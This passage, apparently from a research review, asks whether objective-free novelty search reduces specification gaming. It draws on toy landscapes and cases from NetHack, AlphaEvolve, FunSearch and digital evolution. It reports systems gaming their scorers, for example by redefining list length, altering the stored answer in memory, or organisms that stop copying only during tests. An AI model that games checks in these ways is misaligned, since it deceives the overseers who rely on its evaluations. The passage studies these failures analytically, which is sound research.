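The test brings specification back, but in a weaker form than a full objective. It doesn't rank the candidates that pass, so it can't pull them towards a dead end, but it can still remove stepping stones. On landscape A of the corridor example, positions 0 to 5 score 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 5. Suppose a novelty search starts at position 2, moves one position at a time and requires a score of at least 2. Positions 3 and 4 fail, so the search never breeds from them and cannot reach position 5. If the test is so strict that no early candidate passes, every candidate has a novelty of zero and selection becomes random.

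On landscape B, the same test passes position 5, which has a written score of 5 but is worth nothing. A test rules out an exploit only if it checks for something missing from the faulty score.

Designers sometimes have such a test without regarding it as part of the specification. Simulations of walking humanoids commonly end a trial when the robot's torso drops below a certain height, mainly to save computing time. Dharna and colleagues describe a search for varied gaits in which the researchers removed this rule. The search described each behaviour by the share of time that each foot touched the ground, and the researchers had assumed that values near zero were impossible. The robot fell over and glided along on its hips with its torso and hands in the air, so both feet stayed off the ground for almost the whole trial. The height rule had excluded this behaviour. The glide games the description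 if the researchers wanted only walking, but it is a discovery if they wanted to know what the body could do.

### Screening evolved rewards

*Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) applies open-ended search to objectives. Language models write reward functions as short programs. The system trains a new policy on each one, then scores every policy on every reward in the population. One model uses the results to choose which rewards to vary and how, and another writes the new code. No one specifies a task, so the system needs some other way to discard worthless rewards.

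The first check is technical. Each program has to pass a syntax check and a test run, and the system makes up to three more attempts if it fails. After training, a reward survives only if its own policy scores higher on it than a random policy does and no other policy in the population scores higher still. These invented scores show how the rule works:

| Policy trained on | Score for running forward | Score under a constant reward | Score for a somersault |
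|---|---|---|---|
| Running forward | 50 | 100 | 3 |
| The constant reward | 2 | 100 | 1 |
| The somersault | 10 | 100 | 2 |
| Nothing (random actions) | 1 | 100 | 1 |

The rule keeps the reward for running forward. It rejects the constant reward because random actions earn just as much, and the somersault reward because the running policy scores higher on it than the policy trained for it. A somersault might be worth learning with more training, but the rule keeps only what a policy can learn in a fixed amount of training.

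Bolouri and colleagues also measure variety by behaviour, comparing policies by their scores across all the rewards. Two reward programs with different code count as nearly the same if they lead to similar policies, so a misleading comment, like those in ACES, would not increase the measured variety. For a simulated cheetah, the method produced a backward gallop, a low crawl and repeated vertical jumps.

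The measure of variety depends on the rewards that each method invents. Bolouri and colleagues acknowledge this and add a separate test on ten card-game tasks fixed before the search began. For each method, they took 15 finished policies and trained a controller to switch between them. After 10,000 practice episodes, the controller using Habitats policies won 62% of its comparisons with policies trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes. Without the model that plans which rewards to vary, the figure was 53%. The test covers only the card environment and three runs of the search, but it is better evidence of useful variety than the measure itself.

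The survival rule removes rewards that produce no learning, but it doesn't remove those that train the wrong behavior. Suppose a reward intended for galloping is just as high for sliding through a simulator bug. Its policy learns to slide, outperforms random actions and scores higher than any other policy, so the reward survives. Bolouri and colleagues warn that, outside controlled simulations, their method could produce unintended goals and exploit flaws in evaluation. They call for independent evaluation and human approval before anyone deploys the results.

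## Does searching without an objective reduce specification gaming?

Novelty search still needs a final choice of result, and how designers make that choice probably matters more for specification gaming than anything that happens during the search. People who propose removing the objective can mean at least three things:

- The search ignores the score, but the designers use the score afterwards to pick the result.
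- The search ignores the score, and a person or a second measure picks the result.
- Nobody picks a result, and the output is whatever the search has collected.

Most novelty search experiments return the candidate with the highest score, as does the pseudocode in *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution* (2022). This offers little protection against gaming, because a single exploit with the top score will be returned. Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit that outscores every honest solution, and that the search samples candidates at random. The chance that it has found an exploit, and so returns one, is about 10% after 1,000 candidates and 97% after 35,000, roughly the number novelty search needed in the hard maze.

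If a person or a second measure picks from the search's results, specification gaming should fall, provided that the judge can recognise exploits and the search has also found something better. But the reduction would then come from the judge, which designers could use just as well after an ordinary objective-driven search.

If nobody picks a result from the collection, there is no single result to be gamed, but the designers don't get a walking robot either. Usually someone chooses from the collection later, which only postpones the problem of specification gaming.

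Even a process with no written goal can produce gaming if it contains a test. Lehman and colleagues describe digital organisms that compete to copy themselves, without any fitness function. Charles Ofria wanted to study them while holding their copying speed constant, so his system tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then rose, because the test always used the same inputs and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves whenever they received those inputs.

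Ofria then randomised the inputs, but speeds still rose. Some organisms performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, so one that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could speed up afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each lineage and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. He had not set an objective for the organisms to game, but "does not copy faster during the test" was still a specification of what he wanted.

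### A corridor where getting stuck helped

Letting the score pick can do worse than fail to help. In another corridor, landscape C, the scores are the same as in landscape A, but position 5 is worth nothing:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landscape C: score F | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Landscape C: worth U | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A hill climber that starts at position 2 stops at position 0, as it did on landscape A. That was a failure there, but here position 0 is worth 4, as much as any position in the corridor. The specification error is 4 − 0 = 4 and the search error is 0 − 4 = −4, so the total loss is zero.

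Novelty search eventually crosses the dip at positions 3 and 4, which had kept the climber away from the exploit, and visits position 5 as well. If the designers then pick the result by score, they get nothing of worth. The search error rises from −4 to 0, and the loss rises from 0 to 4.

The next table gives the worth of the result on all three landscapes. The reviewer is idealised and knows the true worth of every position the search visited.

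| Search | Who picks the result | Landscape A | Landscape B | Landscape C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill climber | Score | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Hill climber | Reviewer | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Novelty search | Score | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Novelty search | Reviewer | 5 | 4 | 4 |

If we choose the final position by score, switching from the hill climber to novelty search gains one point on A, changes nothing on B and loses four points on C. Keeping the hill climber but having a reviewer choose recovers all four points on B, because the climber passed through position 4 on its way to position 5. Novelty search with a reviewer does at least as well as any other combination on every landscape. With a reviewer, however, its only gain over the hill climber is one point on A, where the score was already right.

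It is hard to know how often real problems look like landscape C. Exploits that are easy to reach, such as Karl Sims's falling creatures, turn up early and get into collections of anecdotes. An exploit behind a dip stays unknown until someone runs a search good enough to find it, so the recorded cases probably understate how many such exploits exist.

### Stronger exploration finds more exploits

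The NetHack agent that hallucinated the Oracle is the best-documented case of an exploit that earlier searches had missed. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) had a language model compare pairs of game messages and choose the one that looked more like progress. They turned its choices into a reward for each message and divided that by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in that game, so repeating an event soon earned almost nothing. The agent trained on this exploration reward plus the task's own reward for reaching the Oracle.

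By their account it succeeded in about 30% of games, not the 40% that Dharna and colleagues report. The trick takes a long time because the agent has to survive for thousands of turns before a yellow mold appears, and after eating the mold it has to stay near another monster without attacking until that monster happens to look like the Oracle.

An agent trained on the task reward alone didn't find the exploit. Agents given any of three established novelty bonuses made no meaningful progress on the task, finding neither the Oracle nor the exploit. This complicates any simple claim that wider search means more gaming. The agent that found the exploit was a more competent explorer, and its competence came from the language model's knowledge of the game.

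Klissarov and colleagues call the result "misalignment by composition" because, in their account, each reward leads to acceptable behaviour when the agent trains on it alone. Dropping the task reward would avoid combining the rewards, but it would leave the agent with little reason to look for the Oracle. On a repaired version of the task, where success counts only if the agent isn't hallucinating, the agent with only the exploration reward did slightly better than the baselines. The agent with both rewards still solved the repaired task, though less often than it had "solved" the original.

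That last experiment comes close to separating the two failures. The exploration reward dealt with the search problem, since agents without it made no progress, and changing the check dealt with the specification problem. Rewording the language model's prompt also happened to produce an agent that went down the dungeon to find the Oracle, but the loophole remained and another run could have found it.

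Another result from the same study seems to favour dropping the objective. NetHack gives the player a pet, and an agent trained on the game's score killed it in 99.4% of games, partly because killing it earns points. An agent trained only on the language model's reward killed it in 33.4% of games (give or take 25 percentage points) and also got a higher game score. Training without the game's score therefore reduced both search error and a behaviour that most players would avoid.

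The second agent did have an objective, though, and it reflected more of what players want than the game's score did. The language model's reward ranked messages about attacking a kitten among the lowest. A pure novelty score would not discourage killing a pet, because it rewards only newness.

*AlphaEvolve*, which evolves programs with a language model, has also produced inventive exploits. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with it over three months. The system cannot edit the code that scores its programs, but one program got round this by defining its own kind of list and changing what "length" meant for it. One participant reported that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". A separate AI critic looked for known loopholes before each experiment. Participants found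 it useful, but new exploits still appeared during the runs.

Alex Novikov, who worked on an earlier Google DeepMind system called FunSearch, gave Dharna and colleagues a similar list. Some programs returned complex numbers where the scorer expected ordinary ones. One found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match. Novikov suspects that evolving code is more prone to this than evolving more restricted objects. If so, specification gaming depends on what kinds of candidates are possible as well as how widely the search explores them.

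Both systems select programs by score, so their exploits show what a capable search can find, but not what novelty search would do. Nobody measured how often the exploits occurred or compared that rate with a narrower search's. Zhao and colleagues did measure gaps between visible and hidden tests for three search methods and found none reliably safer, but none of the three selected for novelty.

Keeping a varied archive didn't prevent gaming in the puzzle generator ACES, where mislabelled puzzles spread through the archive. Dharna and colleagues also describe an archive-based search for varied test prompts that fooled its own evaluator.

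### The robot that walked on its elbows

Some results of a wide search are hard to classify. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) describes using MAP-Elites to build a large collection of gaits for a six-legged robot, so that it would have alternatives to try if damaged. The search sorted gaits into cells by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and kept the fastest gait in each cell. Lehman and colleagues recount that the researchers thought no gait could fill the cell in which no foot ever touches the ground, but the search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

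Dharna and colleagues compare the elbow walk with the humanoid that glided on its hips, which they call an exploit. But Lehman and colleagues have a separate category for solutions that exceed the experimenters' expectations, and the elbow walk belongs there at least as much as it belongs with the misspecified scores. It involved no obvious fault in the physics, unlike some of the jumping creatures in Sims's simulator, which knocked two of their own corners together and triggered an error in the collision code that threw them into the air.

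As with the gliding humanoid, the right label depends on what the robot is for. Walking on its elbows is very useful if the owner wants a spare gait for a robot with broken feet, but useless if the robot has to carry a camera on its back. The speed score and foot measurements are identical in both cases, so analyzing the score can't settle the question. Someone has to decide which outcome is intended, possibly for the first time, since nobody had thought to rule the gait in or out.

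This case also suggests an advantage of keeping a collection. The elbow walk took one cell, and ordinary six-legged gaits kept theirs. In a search with a single ranking, a strange gait that scored highest would have displaced them. The advantage depends on the cells being labelled correctly, as they were here because the simulator measured foot contact directly. The mislabelled cells in ACES did not provide this protection.

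### How novelty search might still help

The best argument that novelty search reduces gaming is that it does not keep selecting for the same exploit. Once an exploit raises the score, an objective-driven search breeds from it and keeps improving it. A novelty search tends to move on, because repeating a behaviour makes it less novel. *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution* observes that novelty search does not always optimise towards a nearby optimum before exhausting the rest of the space. An exploit that needs many small refinements may therefore never become good enough to outscore other solutions.

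Searching without an objective can leave intended solutions unrefined as well as exploits. Conti and colleagues' novelty-only agent learned to surface for air in Seaquest but remained poor at shooting. This lack of refinement reduces specification gaming only if the exploit needs more refinement than the intended solution. Evidence from digital evolution mostly suggests the opposite, since loopholes are often simpler than the task.

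The argument also needs a behaviour description under which refining the exploit doesn't count as new. If the description of Sims's creatures records where each one ends up, a taller pole that falls further is a new behaviour, and novelty search would reward each increase in height much as the speed score did. If it records the number of steps taken, all falling poles count as the same behaviour and the search would stop rewarding them. A designer who thought of recording steps would already partly understand what was wrong with the score. *Agent Spaces* (2021) makes the general point that the exploration, the diversity and even the final reward in novelty search depend on the beliefs of the person who chose the description.

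A second possible benefit is that novelty search can keep both an honest solution and a useless one when their scores tie. This helps only if the behavior description distinguishes the two and something other than the score breaks the tie. Because novelty search looks for variety, it may also be especially good at finding many kinds of exploit. If an archive holds one honest solution and nine different exploits with the same score, choosing among them at random returns the honest one 10% of the time.

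A reviewer may also find it easier to spot a bad result next to a better one. Someone who has seen only falling creatures might wonder whether the simulator allows anything else, and one clumsy walker in the same collection would show that it does. This requires the collection to contain a decent alternative, and the reviewer to have enough time and enough information not to be fooled, unlike the people who thought the robot claw was holding its object.

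The reviewer's time is the tightest of these limits. Suppose a search has produced 35,000 candidates, 35 of which are exploits that outscore every honest solution. A reviewer who has time for only 20 and picks those with the highest scores will see only exploits. Looking at one candidate from each region of behaviour, as an archive with cells allows, makes the reviewer more likely to see honest solutions.

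The mathematicians in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues faced this problem with an objective-driven search. A run could produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long, so they relied mostly on score charts, pictures of the mathematical objects and the objects themselves. Some let a run continue after it found a good score to see whether a simpler solution would emerge. The mathematicians typically started with short trial runs, looked at the results, rewrote the score and began again.

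Here the reviewers reduced gaming largely by repairing the objective. A novelty search could also help with such repairs. On landscape C it finds position 5, and a designer who notices that position 5 is worthless can correct its score before running anything else. Lehman and colleagues note that exploits have long been useful for finding bugs. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier and got nearly perfect scores almost at once. The software had applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero. This contributed to early work on using evolution to test software. Wide searches are useful for finding exploits on purpose, as long as nobody deploys the top scorer.

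### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to compare objective-driven search with novelty search while varying deception and misspecification separately. The NetHack study changed both the reward and the check, but its novelty-seeking agents made no meaningful progress on the original task, so its results don't show whether such agents game a faulty check more or less than objective-driven ones.

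*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) also comes close to testing this question. It describes an AI agent that proposed training methods to reduce two faults in language models, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and power seeking. In one set of runs, a proposal could proceed only if a second model rated it above 60 on the study's scale for surprise. The filter made the winning methods more novel, and they scored better than those from the unfiltered run at reducing sycophancy and equally well at reducing power seeking. However, the experiment had no known flaw for the methods to exploit. The agent could also resubmit rejected proposals without limit, which gave it many chances to find one that merely sounded surprising.

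*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) comes closer in two respects. Metoyer ran two searches for reward formulas that would help an agent learn small grid-world tasks. Each formula had 12 numbers that set how much the agent earned for events such as seeing a new view or picking up an object. A formula's score was roughly the agent's average success rate over training. One search, an evolutionary method called CMA-ES, used the scores to decide where to look next. The other drew 120 formulas at random in advance and used the scores only to choose among them.

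The guided search reached a top score of 0.707, against 0.610 for the random search. Metoyer then retrained the three best formulas from each search with fresh random seeds. All three from the guided search fell, by 0.10 to 0.18, and all three from the random search rose, by 0.02 to 0.11. After retraining, the best formula from the guided search scored 0.596 and the best from the random search scored 0.632. This fits the idea that following a noisy score collects lucky results along with good ones.

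This evidence is weak, though. The random search also kept its top scorers, so their scores should have fallen on average in the retest too. That they rose was probably partly luck. The formula from the guided search also did better on a task that neither search had used. The retest could reveal lucky scores, but not an exploit that worked under every seed.

Metoyer also tested an exploit directly, by adding a button that set all the agent's "needs" to zero and rewarded the agent for pressing it. With the button, the score of the guided search's formula fell from 0.829 to 0.136 on one task, below that of an agent trained on the task reward alone. In an earlier study with a similar button, agents stopped solving the task even though solving it was still optimal under their reward. This report counts that as a search error, caused by an exploit that gives reward early but leads to no further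 reward, much like the phantom crafting table in Minecraft.

The study included an agent with a novelty bonus, but only in the tests without the button. The button wouldn't have attracted that agent anyway, because the button acts on needs that aren't part of a novelty bonus. A fair comparison would need an exploit that raises the task's own score, so that it could mislead every search.
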